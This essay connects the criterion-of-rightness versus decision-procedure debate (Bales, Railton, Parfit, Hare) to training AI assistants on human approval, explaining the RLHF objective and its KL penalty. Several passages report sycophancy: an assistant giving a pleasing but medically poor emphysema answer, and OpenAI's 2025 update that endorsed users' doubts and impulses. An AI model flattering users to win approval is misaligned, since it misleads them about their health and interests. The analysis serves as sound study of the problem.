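# Criterion of Rightness and Decision Procedure in Training AI on Human Approval

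## Training on human approval, and what a moral theory is asked to do

A criterion of rightness is what makes an act right, whether or not anyone can apply it when choosing. A decision procedure is the method an agent uses to choose what to do. Moral philosophers separated the two mainly to defend consequentialism, the family of views on which an act's rightness depends only on consequences. The distinction has a newer use in artificial intelligence, where developers train chat assistants and other systems partly by rewarding answers that people approve of. One can ask whether approval can guide such a system without being what makes its actions right.

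A user asks an assistant whether lung reduction surgery will fix their subcutaneous emphysema, which is air collecting under the skin. The assistant replies that the surgery may help but is not certain to. The user finds the answer clear and polite and gives it a thumbs-up. But the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which calls for a drainage tube between the ribs. The user spends the next week reading about surgeons instead of going to a hospital.

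The question and answer are real, but the thumbs-up and the lost week were added. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took questions from a website where doctors answer patients and had a language model answer them too. Four physicians graded 150 of the model's answers and rated 44% as low in accuracy. Lay participants who then rated a selection gave the low-accuracy answers about the same marks for validity, trustworthiness and completeness as they gave doctors' answers, and reported a strong tendency to follow the advice. Language models have become much better at medicine since then, but the finding is about how people rate answers, and people have not changed. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* mentions a case of actual harm, in which a ChatGPT user was hospitalized with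 bromism (bromide poisoning) after following advice on how to eat less salt.

Saying that the assistant "did the right thing by its training" when it gave the emphysema answer could mean that the answer was of a kind that scores well, or that it was what the developers wanted. The first may well be true, since training made answers that people like more probable, and the user liked this one. The second is false, because the developers rewarded approval as a sign of a helpful answer, and this answer did not help. Neither claim settles whether it was right to give the answer, which depends on what makes an act right. Anyone who thinks that approval makes an act right must count the thumbs-up in the assistant's favour, regardless of the medical outcome.

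### How approval training works

Here, approval means a favourable judgment on an action or answer, made by a human or by a model standing in for one. The overseer is the person or process whose approval counts. Approval training means adjusting a model so that its outputs receive more approval. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an early version for language models that is small enough to follow step by step.

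The researchers began with GPT-2, an OpenAI language model that assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. For each prompt, the model wrote four continuations and a paid labeller picked the best. They asked labellers to choose the best one because people in early trials had struggled to give consistent scores on an absolute scale.

These picks were the data for a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Training sets the numbers so that they predict what people picked. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, then the predicted chance that a person picks answer $b$ out of four is

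$$P(b)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{e^{r(x,y_0)}+e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}+e^{r(x,y_3)}}$$

and training moves the scores towards values that make the actual picks as probable as possible. If there are only two answers, equal scores mean an even chance for each, and a lead of one point means a 73% chance for the leader. Only the differences matter. Adding ten points to every answer to the same prompt would leave all the predictions unchanged, so the scores carry information about which answer people liked better and none about whether any of the answers was good enough to act on.

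The language model is trained next, starting from a copy of the original. The model being trained is called the policy because it maps situations to actions, in this case prompts to probabilities of answers. It produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Ziegler and colleagues ran two million of these rounds. For tasks that involved continuing a passage of fiction in a given style, training with about 5,000 human comparisons produced text that people preferred to the original model's 86% of the time. Nearly all the approval that shaped the policy was therefore predicted by the reward model, for answers that no person had read.

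The remaining ingredient is a penalty for moving away from the starting point. With it, the objective has the form that still appears in a recent textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026):

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\rho(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

The objective is the average score of the policy $\pi$'s answers to prompts $x$ from the training set $D$, minus $\beta$ times the policy's divergence from the starting model $\rho$. Training seeks the policy that maximises this objective. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of $\pi(y\mid x)/\rho(y\mid x)$. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as the policy comes to favour answers that the starting model would rarely have given.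 The developer chooses $\beta$, which sets the size of the penalty for divergence.

The objective has an exact solution, which shows how much $\beta$ matters. The best policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose that the starting model is equally likely to tell the emphysema patient that surgery may help or to go to a hospital today, and that the reward model scores the surgery answer one point higher. With $\beta=1$, the best policy gives the surgery answer 2.7 times as often as the other. With $\beta=0.1$, it does so about 22,000 times as often. When $\beta$ is small, a modest error in the reward model can therefore make the assistant give the worse answer almost every time.

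The penalty exists because a reward model is reliable only for text like the samples people compared, and a policy free to move far from the starting model may find answers that score well only because the reward model misjudges them. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep the text varied, coherent and on topic, since they had asked labellers to judge style alone. The penalty does not take the patient's interests into account, and if the starting model was already inclined to recommend surgery, it helps to preserve that inclination.

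The step from predicting picks to maximizing the prediction is also less principled than the formula makes it seem. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes the same kind of objective and acknowledges that there was no good reason to use the raw score as the reward, other than that earlier researchers had done so.

The quality of the picks is a separate question. On the task of writing text with positive sentiment, Ziegler and colleagues agreed with their hired labellers' picks 38% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. They also warned that success with the same labellers who supplied the training data does not show that the labellers' judgments capture "what we really care about". *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) reported that users rated an assistant told to put accuracy first as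 less respectful and less satisfying than an ordinary one, although it was much better at keeping its correct answers under pressure.

There is still a strong case for training on approval. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) points out that for many tasks people can judge an outcome more easily than they can produce or teach the behaviour that leads to it. Most of us can choose the better of two summaries, even though few of us could write down what makes a summary good. But the emphysema patient gave the thumbs-up after reading the answer and before anything had followed from it, so the patient never judged an outcome. Judging the answer well would have taken the medical knowledge that the patient was asking for.

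### What developers reward now

Developers now mix several sources of reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates the models behind ChatGPT. The model first learns to imitate a broad set of ideal responses. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers for being correct, helpful, safe, popular with users and in line with the Model Spec, OpenAI's written account of how its models should behave. The relative weights of these signals shape the result. In an April 2025 update, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a further signal. It began withdrawing the update three days after release because the model had become so eager to please that it endorsed users' doubts and impulses. OpenAI thinks the new signal was one of several changes that together weakened the main reward signal. Some expert testers had felt that something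 was off, but the company launched the update because users who tried the model liked it, a decision it later called wrong.

Models have taken over part of the judging. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) introduced a method in which people write a list of principles and a model does the grading, with no human labels for harmful outputs. The list has since grown into a long document about character and values, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). It distinguishes helpfulness from pleasing the user and says that helpfulness should reflect care for people's deep interests, including their long-term wellbeing. By that standard the emphysema answer was unhelpful, whatever its rating. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, Claude models also use the document to generate training data, including rankings of possible responses. People still take part.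 Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its paid crowd workers.

Some tasks can be graded without human approval, because a program can run the code or compare the result with a known answer. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek trains its model differently on these tasks than on others. Where answers are easy to check, rules and test cases supply the reward. For everything else, DeepSeek has replaced the kind of reward model described above with a generative one, a language model that reasons about an answer under a rubric, or list of marking criteria. The same network answers and judges, and training improves it at both. DeepSeek says a small, varied set of human annotations is enough, because the model can extend them to new cases by its own reasoning.

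Reward models built on preferences apply almost anywhere but can be opaque, as *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes. Automatic checks are reliable but need an outcome that a program can verify, which a worried patient's question doesn't provide. Somebody has to judge the answer, or write the principles by which a model will judge it, so training still relies on approval in the kind of conversation that went wrong in the opening case.

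### Act-consequentialism

People want a moral theory to explain what makes acts right and to help them decide what to do. Philosophers worked out the difference between the two largely in arguments over act-consequentialism, the view that an act is right if and only if its consequences are at least as good as those of any other act open to the agent at the time.

The most familiar version is act utilitarianism, which measures consequences by well-being. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, gives a schematic way to apply it. We list the acts the agent could perform, say $A_1$ to $A_7$, and rank the worlds that would result, $W(A_1)$ to $W(A_7)$, by total well-being. An act that leads to a top-ranked world is right, and every other act is wrong. Whether the act was a crime, broke a rule or came from a selfish motive matters only insofar as it affects well-being.

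In the emphysema case, the assistant could have said that surgery may help, told the user to go to a hospital, asked about symptoms, or declined to answer. We can compare the results of these responses without settling whether a language model performs acts in the full moral sense. The user's brief satisfaction has some weight in the ranking, but far less than an untreated lung, and the thumbs-up has no weight of its own.

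The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* lists eleven claims that the classic utilitarians held together. Most of them are logically independent, and later consequentialists have kept some and dropped others. One of the claims is that whether an act is right depends on its actual consequences rather than its foreseeable ones. On that view, the answer about surgery would have been right if, by luck, it had sent the user to a surgeon who spotted the collapsed lung sooner than a hospital would have. A consequentialist who looks to foreseeable consequences would still call it wrong.

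Consequentialists also disagree about what is good. Some say pleasure, some add knowledge or friendship, and some say the satisfaction of preferences. Even on the preference view, which might seem to make approval what matters, the emphysema patient's thumbs-up need not count as evidence that the answer was good. A person may want to drink what is in a glass because they think it is beer, when it is acid. Defenders of the preference view have responded to such examples by counting only informed preferences, and the patient's thumbs-up was not informed in the relevant way.

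Act utilitarianism counts all well-being, anywhere and at any time. Eggleston observes that Plato's dialogues still please or displease students, so the exact moral value of acts from more than two thousand years ago is still changing. Nobody could have worked out that value beforehand. This would be a serious objection if a moral theory also had to be a method for choosing, but consequentialists reply that a criterion of rightness need not be a decision procedure.

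Other moral theories can use the same reply. Someone who thinks promises bind us whatever the consequences still has to say how a forgetful person should keep them, and the best method may be a diary rather than reflection on duty. Approval training does not favour one theory over another. Leike and colleagues describe reward modelling as agnostic about the ethical paradigm, provided people can supply enough feedback.

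Developers use the term "decision procedure" more narrowly than philosophers do. Askell and colleagues contrast decision procedures, by which they mean something like explicit rules, with good judgment. In the philosophical sense, any method of selecting what to do is a decision procedure, including judgment and whatever method a trained network has come to use, even if nobody can state it.

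## What makes an act right and how to decide what to do

To state a criterion of rightness is to say that an act is right if and only if it has some property F, and that it is right because it has F. For act-consequentialists, F is having the best available consequences. Plato's *Euthyphro* shows why the "because" is essential. Euthyphro suggests that piety is whatever all the gods love. Socrates asks whether the gods love pious things because they are pious, or whether these things are pious because the gods love them, and the two men agree on the former. So even if the gods love every pious thing and nothing else, their love does not make anything pious. Bales (1973), in *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?*, uses the exchange to explain what he means by right-making characteristics, the properties that make right acts right.

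A decision procedure has to take an agent from what they know to a choice of act in the time available. It also has to describe that act in terms the agent can use. Suppose someone wonders whether to turn on the heating and a friend replies, "Yes, if and only if nothing else you could do would have better consequences." The reply is correct by act-consequentialist standards, but the person still doesn't know whether to turn the heating on. They could follow the advice to toss a coin, though it may be worse advice.

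Neither a criterion of rightness nor a decision procedure entails the other. Two people may both think that only consequences make acts right, though one estimates consequences before every choice and the other follows rules learned in childhood. The criterion alone does not settle which does better, because that depends on how well people predict consequences and how much time they have. People with different criteria can also share a procedure. A utilitarian and a Kantian, who thinks that some duties bind us whatever the consequences, may both keep their promises without deliberating but disagree about why keeping them is right. Even if a procedure never picked a wrong act, we might not know what makes acts right, just as we can know that the gods love everything pious without knowing what piety is.

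### The complaint that nobody could apply the theory

Bales first published his argument in English in 1971, when critics often rejected act-utilitarianism because attempts to use it seemed bound to go wrong. A bystander who stops to compare the results of saving a drowning man with those of not saving him has in effect chosen to let him drown. Trivial choices are also a problem, because at any moment we could take one step to the left, or two, and it would be absurd to work out the consequences of each.

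Some critics thought the method was incoherent as well as slow. Suppose an agent can do either A or B. A conscientious act-utilitarian compares the consequences, but making the comparison is also an act, so the agent has a third option, C. Deciding whether to do C means comparing A, B and C, which is a further option, D, and so on without end.

Richard Brandt, who favoured rule-utilitarianism, asked what would happen if everyone reasoned as an act-utilitarian. He imagined a Frenchman in wartime England, where the government has asked people to save gas and electricity. The man must decide whether to keep his room at 50°F or heat it to 70°F. If nearly everyone else complies, the extra gas he uses will not affect the war, and he will be warm. If too few comply, the country will lose the war whatever he does, and he may as well be warm. He therefore turns up the heating in either case. But if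 everyone in England reasoned this way, the country would lose the war.

Defenders such as J. J. C. Smart answered that utilitarians can use rules of thumb. They can keep promises out of habit, because keeping them usually turns out best and there is often no time to think. Critics replied that the utilitarian must still decide each time whether to follow the rule, so the regress starts again.

Bales thought both sides wrongly assumed that anyone who accepts the act-utilitarian account of what makes acts right must choose by estimating and comparing probable consequences. The right acts may be those with the best consequences even if estimating consequences is a hopeless way to find them. The objections themselves depend on a criterion of rightness. Calculating while a man drowns is a bad response only if letting him drown is wrong, which act-utilitarianism implies it is. Bales points out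 that we can't call a procedure bad for act-utilitarians without comparing the acts it selects with the acts their theory counts as right.

The distinction does not answer every objection. Bales accepts that Brandt has found a serious flaw in the act-utilitarian criterion if it really does make it right for the Frenchman to be warm while others go cold. He rejects only the further argument about what would happen if everyone reasoned this way. He says it is logically impossible for everyone to turn up the heating without harming the war effort, so they could not all be right to think it harmless. If they all sincerely estimated that it was harmless, the fault would lie in their estimates rather than in the criterion. This does not fully answer the argument, because once enough people have turned up the heating, each of them may correctly believe that the war is lost whatever he or she does.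 Each act may then have the best consequences open to that person even though together the acts are disastrous, which would be a problem for the criterion itself.

*Utilitarianism for and against* (Smart and Williams, 1973) summarises Bales as arguing that how well act-utilitarianism works as a decision procedure has nothing to do with whether it correctly explains what makes acts right. A bad procedure is no evidence against the criterion, but we need the criterion to judge that the procedure is bad. Bales compares this with physics. Someone in a burning building who stopped to calculate whether they would survive a jump would die in the flames, but nobody concludes from this that Newton's laws are no help in dealing with the world. A true criterion would likewise give us something to look for and a way to test rules of thumb, laws and social policies. Hooker argues in *The Role(s) of Rules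 in Consequentialist Ethics* that consequentialists should prescribe a decision procedure in which rules dominate.

Frazier (1994), in *Act Utilitarianism and Decision Procedures* (*Utilitas*), judges the reply effective "even if somewhat unappealing". It may be unappealing because people want guidance from a moral theory and Bales offers very little. He suggests that utilitarians look at which ways of acting have proved useful in the past. But the effects of past acts are still spreading, and nobody has added them up. Smart assumed that remote effects become insignificant, but admitted that he did not know how to prove it. If he was wrong, we may have no better grounds for ranking rules than for ranking single acts, and the criterion could be true without helping anyone choose between rules or between acts. This does not refute Bales's argument, because he was defending only the possibility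 that the criterion is true. But anyone who wants to use the criterion to pick a decision procedure also needs evidence about how well different procedures work.

### Pursuing the best outcome without aiming at it

Bales left open what it would be like to accept a criterion of rightness but make decisions another way. Railton, in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984), describes two attentive husbands. When a friend praises John's care for his wife Anne, John says that people should help each other when they are especially well placed to, and that he knows Anne's needs better than anyone. Anne might be hurt to overhear this. Juan, praised in the same way, says that he loves his wife Linda and that it means a lot to him to do things for her. When the friend asks about all the needier people he could be helping, Juan replies that the world is better for having such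 relationships, and that nobody could have one while always asking who is in most need. He also accepts that he can't always put family first.

Both men can defend their marriages on moral grounds. John looks after Anne for those reasons, while Juan looks after Linda because he loves her and considers the moral justification when someone asks about it.

Railton argues that Juan's love need not be merely a means to an end, using the example of a tennis player whose obsession with winning keeps him from playing his best. A coach tells him to devote himself to the game and think less about the score. He does, comes to enjoy tennis for its own sake, and plays better. His new attitude is sincere even though he would have given it up if his game had not improved, and he does not have to hide from himself that he wants to win.

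Railton uses such cases to separate two views that often share a name. Subjective consequentialism prescribes a way of deliberating. Whenever we face a choice, we should try to determine which available act would most promote the good, and then try to do it. Objective consequentialism is a criterion of rightness, on which an act is right if, of the acts available to the agent, it would in fact most promote the good. Railton thinks that Juan may well be a sophisticated consequentialist, someone committed to leading the life that objective consequentialism favours but not to any particular way of making decisions.

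Such a person is still a consequentialist because he meets a counterfactual condition. Juan does not usually act for the sake of doing what is right, but he would try to change how he lives if he came to think it morally indefensible. He can have this commitment without thinking about it on an ordinary evening.

The condition depends on what Juan thinks, and he may be mistaken. If his devotion to Linda began to do serious harm without his noticing, he would carry on as before. Railton concedes that sophisticated consequentialists can only try to meet the condition and will sometimes fail because their information is imperfect. So the condition protects against a bad procedure only as far as the agent, or somebody else, can find out that it has become bad.

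There are many ordinary reasons not to deliberate like a consequentialist. Railton mentions a timid employee who knows he will lose his nerve if he thinks about whether to ask for a raise, and a tightrope walker who must not reflect on the value of concentration. He answers the regress about how long to deliberate by pointing out that most of us are already disposed to spend more time on decisions that seem more important. We don't deliberate about whether to use these dispositions each time, and a consequentialist can approve of them because they work well.

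A disposition that works well overall will sometimes produce wrong acts. Someone who has learned to help immediately in emergencies will occasionally do harm that a moment's thought would have prevented. Acquiring the disposition may still be right if people without it do worse and nobody can acquire one that operates only when speed is best.

Bales proposed measuring rules by how many right acts they lead to. Railton adds that the amount at stake in each act matters too. Suppose ten people ask an assistant about chest pain. Nine have a strained muscle and one is having a heart attack. The rule "tell them to rest at home" picks the best answer nine times out of ten, and the rule "send them to hospital" only once. If a needless trip loses one unit of well-being and an untreated heart attack loses a hundred, the first rule loses a hundred units in total and the second loses nine. A consequentialist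 would therefore choose the second rule over the first, even though it picks the best answer less often.

Critics have complained that a view with no fixed method of deliberation is too vague to guide anyone. Railton replies that the criterion is definite and that the choice of method is an empirical question. He adds that a consequentialist who recommended one method regardless of consequences would be "a self-contradicting one". Recommending a method is itself an act, so by the consequentialist's own criterion, whether it is right depends on its consequences. A consequentialist who recommends calculation because the evidence favours it may be wrong about the evidence but is not inconsistent.

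### Wrong acts from the best motives

In Railton's extended version of the Juan case, Juan and Linda live apart and see each other every other week. One week she seems depressed, and he makes an extra trip to be with her. The fare would have paid for a well in a drought-stricken village, and Juan knows that sending the money to Oxfam would do more good, even allowing for Linda's unhappiness and his own guilt. Railton concludes that Juan acts wrongly but may still have the character he ought to have. If he were the kind of person who could have stayed at home, he would have been less devoted to Linda, and perhaps more cynical and self-centred, and would have done less good over his life.

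*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984) gives a general account of such cases. Parfit calls a theory indirectly self-defeating when people who try to achieve the aims it gives them achieve those aims less well. He sets aside cases of incompetence, such as a thief who keeps getting caught, and asks us to imagine a man who never does what will be worse for himself and whose face always gives him away when he lies. The man's car breaks down in the desert at night, and he offers the only passing driver a reward, payable when they reach his home. Both know that once he is home, paying will no longer be in his interest, so the driver leaves him there. The stranded man is harmed by his disposition, since he made no bad choice at any point.

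Parfit thinks that consequentialism is probably indirectly self-defeating when we consider people together, meaning that the world would be worse if everyone were a "pure do-gooder", always disposed to do whatever they believe will make the outcome best. Most happiness comes from acting on strong desires, such as love for particular people or the wish to do one's work well, and pure do-gooders would seldom act on these. They would also be prone to self-deception. Someone who wants another person dead can easily come to believe that the death would be for the best, so it is better if people are strongly disposed not to kill even when killing seems best. Parfit asks what would follow if a world of pure do-gooders were worse overall, without trying to prove that it would be.

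Parfit thinks this counts very little against consequentialism. If a world of pure do-gooders would be worse, the harm would come from a disposition that consequentialism itself implies we should not all have. He compares this to a patient who dies after refusing his doctor's advice to move to a healthier climate. The advice is not to blame. A theory would be what Parfit calls directly self-defeating if the harm came from people successfully doing what it requires, and he thinks this might refute it.

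The drawback is that people with the best motives will sometimes knowingly do wrong. Parfit's example is Clare, who could either give her child some benefit or give a stranger much greater benefits. She benefits her child because she loves him. As a consequentialist, she believes she has acted wrongly, but she also believes it would be wrong to rid herself of the love that led her to do it. Parfit calls this blameless wrongdoing. If someone objects that she could have acted differently, Clare can reply that she would have done so only if her motives had been different, and that different motives would have made things worse overall. A critic may say the theory then requires the impossible, because she cannot both have the best motives and always act rightly. Parfit answers that she can always avoid doing anything that deserves blame, and thinks this is enough to respect the principle that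 "ought" implies "can".

Parfit argues that an act can be wrong even if it comes from a motive or disposition that one ought to have, and his example does not depend on consequentialism. An enemy will kill a man's children unless the man lets himself be filmed in some obscene act. The man ought to agree, although he knows that the enemy will later use the film to blackmail him into helping with minor crimes, and that he will help in order to save his career. He can't escape by resigning, because the enemy would then kill the children. But if he refuses to help with a crime, he loses his career and the children are safe. So he ought to become and remain disposed to help, yet he acts wrongly each time he helps.

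Parfit's claim about blame is less secure than his claim about wrongness. Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, imagines a demon who will torture everyone forever unless you take a pill that makes you want others to suffer, and who will do the same if you ever lose this desire. You ought to take the pill. If you later hurt someone because you enjoy it, you are acting on a motive that it would be wrong for you to lose, just as Clare was, but you are malicious and deserve disapproval. Chappell concludes that something else must excuse Clare. He suggests that she at least aims at something good, her child's well-being, even if she gives it too much weight. This seems right, and it means that having the best disposition does not fully excuse the agent, let alone justify the act.

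### Theories that nobody should believe

So far the consequentialist has had to give up only some kinds of deliberation. Railton asks whether having to give up consequentialist thinking altogether would refute the theory. He imagines an all-knowing demon who punishes humanity terribly to the extent that people do not follow a Kantian morality. Sophisticated consequentialists would then have reason to become Kantians, and perhaps even to erase consequentialism from human memory.

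Railton denies that the theory would be false in such a world. He distinguishes a theory's truth-conditions, which are what has to be the case for it to be true, from its acceptance-conditions, which are the circumstances in which people ought to accept it. A patient's belief that an operation is perfectly safe may help the patient recover, but that does not make the operation safe. Similarly, the demon changes what people ought to believe about morality without changing the criterion of rightness. People have reason to convert only because conversion prevents so much suffering, which is a consequentialist reason.

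Parfit calls a theory self-effacing if it implies that everyone ought to believe some other theory. He argues that this would not make the theory self-defeating, because people who did what it required would still bring about the best outcome. He also imagines that Satan knows which moral theory is best and arranges for belief in it to have bad effects by that theory's own standards. For example, if the best theory forbids deceit, believing it makes people more deceitful despite their intentions. This would give us a reason not to believe the best theory, but it could not make another theory better.

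Bernard Williams was not satisfied with this kind of defence. Railton reports him as saying that consequentialism is in grave trouble if it may have to "usher itself from the scene" as a way of making decisions in important areas of life. According to Parfit, Williams also claimed that a wholly self-effacing theory would cease to be effective, and would no longer deserve its name because it would determine nothing about how people think. Parfit finds the claim about the name puzzling, since Williams allowed that the theory would require people's ways of thinking to be for the best, which is a specific demand. The theory could also remain effective. If consequentialists got everyone to believe a morality that worked better, and then forgot having done so, people's new beliefs and the good results would both be effects of consequentialism, even though nobody held it any more.

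That reply shows that the theory had an effect, but not that it would keep having the right one. Railton's converts no longer meet the counterfactual condition. If the demon went away, a sophisticated consequentialist would reconsider, but a sincere Kantian with no memory of consequentialism would have no reason to. Parfit recognizes that conditions change, and a morality that once had the best effects might come to increase the risk of a disaster such as nuclear war. People who had forgotten why they adopted it would not think to revise it for that reason, so he suggests that a few people should go on believing the original theory and keep evidence of what happened. He also doubts that consequentialism would be wholly self-effacing. Williams's complaint therefore has some force as a warning about what happens when nobody is left to apply the criterion, even if it does not show that the criterion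 is false.

Whether being self-effacing could count against a moral theory depends on what morality is. Chappell argues that it could not. Any sane moral theory requires us to avoid disaster, and a demon could make abandoning the theory the only way to do so. Every sane theory is therefore self-effacing in some possible situation. One of these theories must be correct, and a correct moral theory is correct in every possible situation, including those where it is self-effacing. So being possibly self-effacing does not count against a theory, and therefore being actually self-effacing does not either.

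The argument is hard to resist for anyone who thinks that moral theories are true or false regardless of what people think of them. John Mackie thought that we invent morality, and he dismissed act-utilitarianism as "the ethics of fantasy" because people would seldom live up to it. Parfit agrees that if morality is an invention, it is plausible to reject a theory for asking too much of people. He also allows that if morality is a social product, we may require a moral theory to be one that everyone could openly accept, which no self-effacing theory could be. He leaves the question open, but Bales's more modest point doesn't depend on the answer, because people who invent a standard for judging acts may still find that consulting it at every choice is a poor way to meet it.

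### A criterion that does not mention the procedure

All these arguments need a criterion that we can state without mentioning the procedure being examined. Suppose we defined the right act as whatever Juan's love for Linda moves him to do. Then the trip could not be wrong, however many wells the fare could have paid for, and we would have no grounds for preferring one character to another. We can test for this problem by looking for a case in which an agent follows the procedure perfectly and still acts wrongly. If the definitions rule out such a case, the procedure has become the criterion.

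Some theories come close to this line. Eggleston uses "indirect utilitarianism" for views like Railton's and R. M. Hare's, which separate the decision procedure from the criterion of rightness. Railton warns against confusing his view with theories that change the criterion. Robert Adams, for example, considered the view that we have a duty to do an act if and only if the most useful kind of conscience we could have would demand it. On that view, people can go wrong by following their conscience unless it is of the most useful kind. Railton refuses to redefine rightness this way because he thinks even the most useful conscience may sometimes demand an act that is not for the best.

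If piety just is what the gods love, Euthyphro's definition fails the test, because the gods could then never love the wrong thing. A developer's definition of a good answer as one that people approve of fails for the same reason. If a good answer is instead one that leaves the user better off, the emphysema patient gave a thumbs-up to a bad one. A developer can state this criterion even with no way to calculate how much better off an answer will leave someone, but needs some evidence besides approval to find out how often approval departs from it.

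## Hare's two levels of moral thinking

Someone who accepts a criterion of rightness but doubts that people should consult it at every choice must find another method for them to use. Bales suggested looking at which ways of acting had proved useful, and Railton called the choice of method an empirical question. R. M. Hare, an Oxford philosopher, went further and described how the method should be selected. He was a utilitarian who thought people should seldom reason like utilitarians in daily life. His fullest account is *Moral Thinking* (1981), which developed ideas from his essays and lectures of the 1970s.

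Hare's *Moral Conflicts* (1978) starts from cases in which people feel guilty about doing what they think they ought to do. In one, he has promised his children a picnic on the river when a lifelong friend from Australia, in Oxford only for that afternoon, turns up and wants to see the colleges. Hare may decide to show the friend round and still feel that he ought not to be breaking his promise. In a more serious case, he is smuggling a young woman out of East Berlin in his luggage, and the border guards ask what is in the trunk. He lies, quite sure that he ought to, but still feels guilty, and he thinks he would be a worse man if he felt no guilt.

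Hare explains the guilt by distinguishing two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, we act on fairly simple principles we learned in the past, such as "do not lie". At the critical level, we work out what to do from the facts of the case and the effects on everyone involved, without giving those principles any authority. He feels guilty at the border because of his upbringing, but his confidence comes from critical thinking.

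### Archangels and proles

Hare argues that critical thinking follows from the logic of the word "ought". If I judge that I ought to do something to you, I must accept the same judgment about every exactly similar case, including an imaginary one in which I am in your position and have your desires. *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education* (McDonough, 1992) illustrates this with a driver who wants to park where someone has left a bicycle. The driver should move the bicycle if the driver badly wants the space and the owner hardly minds, but not if the owner minds more than the driver wants to park. Since the only acceptable judgment is one that does the best overall for everybody affected, Hare concludes that critical thinking gives the same verdicts as act-utilitarianism.

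Hare describes two imaginary characters who each use only one of the levels. The archangel has superhuman knowledge and powers of thought and no human weaknesses. In a new situation, he takes in all its features and the results of every option and sees at once what to do, so he doesn't need learned principles. The prole, named after the underclass in Orwell's *1984*, cannot think critically at all, even with time to spare. He has to get his principles from other people, by education or imitation.

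Real people are part archangel and part prole, to degrees that vary between people and over time. How far someone should rely on critical thinking depends on how well they can do it, and Hare says philosophy cannot settle that for them. People who overrate themselves risk becoming fallen archangels. In *Ethical theory and utilitarianism*, Hare says he is more likely to depart from his principles too readily than to apply them too rigidly.

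For Hare, the right act is whatever the archangel would judge right, and intuitive thinking gives the rest of us an approximation of his judgments. The criterion of rightness is therefore separate from the decision procedure, since a prole can faithfully follow excellent principles and still do something the archangel would judge wrong. Hare adds that a Kantian could use the same structure. The archangel would then apply the categorical imperative directly to each case, and ordinary people would adopt the maxims that bring them closest to his conclusions.

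### Selecting a principle

Learned principles have to be fairly simple, because people cannot learn very complicated ones and a principle that fits only one situation is no help in the next. Hare compares people without such principles to a driver who has forgotten how to drive and must decide from scratch, at every moment, what to do with the steering wheel and the brake.

To compare two principles, Hare weighs the good or harm each would do in a case by how likely people are to meet that case. His example is seat belts. If belts reduce the risk of injury in 95% of severe collisions and increase it in 5%, it is rational to wear one, even though a belt may keep an unconscious driver in a burning car. He thinks philosophers give rare cases too much weight when they attack utilitarianism with the story of a sheriff who hangs an innocent man for the general good, knowing that nobody will ever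 find out. We recoil because we have learned a principle that suits common cases, so our reaction is poor evidence about what would be right in such a strange one.

We also have to look at what happens when people accept a principle, which may differ from what would happen if they obeyed it perfectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* distinguishes these as acceptance utility and observance utility. For a principle $R$, we can write them roughly as

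$$O(R)=\sum_s p(s)\,u\big(s,R(s)\big)\qquad\qquad A(R)=\sum_s p(s)\,u\big(s,a_R(s)\big)$$

where $p(s)$ is the probability of situation $s$ and $u$ is the good that an act does there. Observance utility $O$ uses $R(s)$, the act that the principle requires. Acceptance utility $A$ uses $a_R(s)$, the act that someone who has accepted the principle actually performs. The encyclopedia's example is a principle that permits adultery when a marriage is breaking up anyway. Perfect observance might do more good than a flat prohibition, but people who want an affair are good at deciding that their marriages are over.

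A principle that would do more good than another if people observed it perfectly can do less good when people accept it and apply it imperfectly. In an invented example, people are tempted to lie on a hundred occasions. A lie would do ten units of good on each of five occasions and five units of harm on each of the other 95. People who accept "never lie", and keep to it, gain and lose nothing. People who accept "lie only when it does more good than harm" would gain 50 units if they observed it perfectly. But if they also talk themselves into lying on 20 of the harmful occasions, they lose 100 units and end up 50 worse off than with the strict rule, so Hare would teach the strict rule.

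Hare deals in the same way with a case like Brandt's Frenchman, in which someone is tempted to use electricity during a power crisis against the government's instructions. If parents taught their children to make an exception whenever their own use would do no harm, Hare says, nearly everyone would use electricity. That is a reason not to teach the exception, but it doesn't settle whether a single person who makes one acts wrongly. Hare thinks they do, because he would not agree to others taking advantage of his restraint, and because he counts being cheated as a harm even to people who never find out. He admits that some readers will think this too far from ordinary utilitarianism to be called utilitarian. The argument also holds only if people mind being cheated enough to outweigh the benefit to the cheat.

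### Instilling it

Hare imagines an archangel who has to bring up ordinary children. They would lack the time, information and self-control to reason well in his way on every occasion, so he implants good general principles in them. He does this so firmly that the children cannot break a principle without "the greatest repugnance" and feel indignant when other people do. Hare refuses to call these principles rules of thumb, because a navigator who departs from a rule of thumb, which is only a way to save time and thought, feels no compunction.

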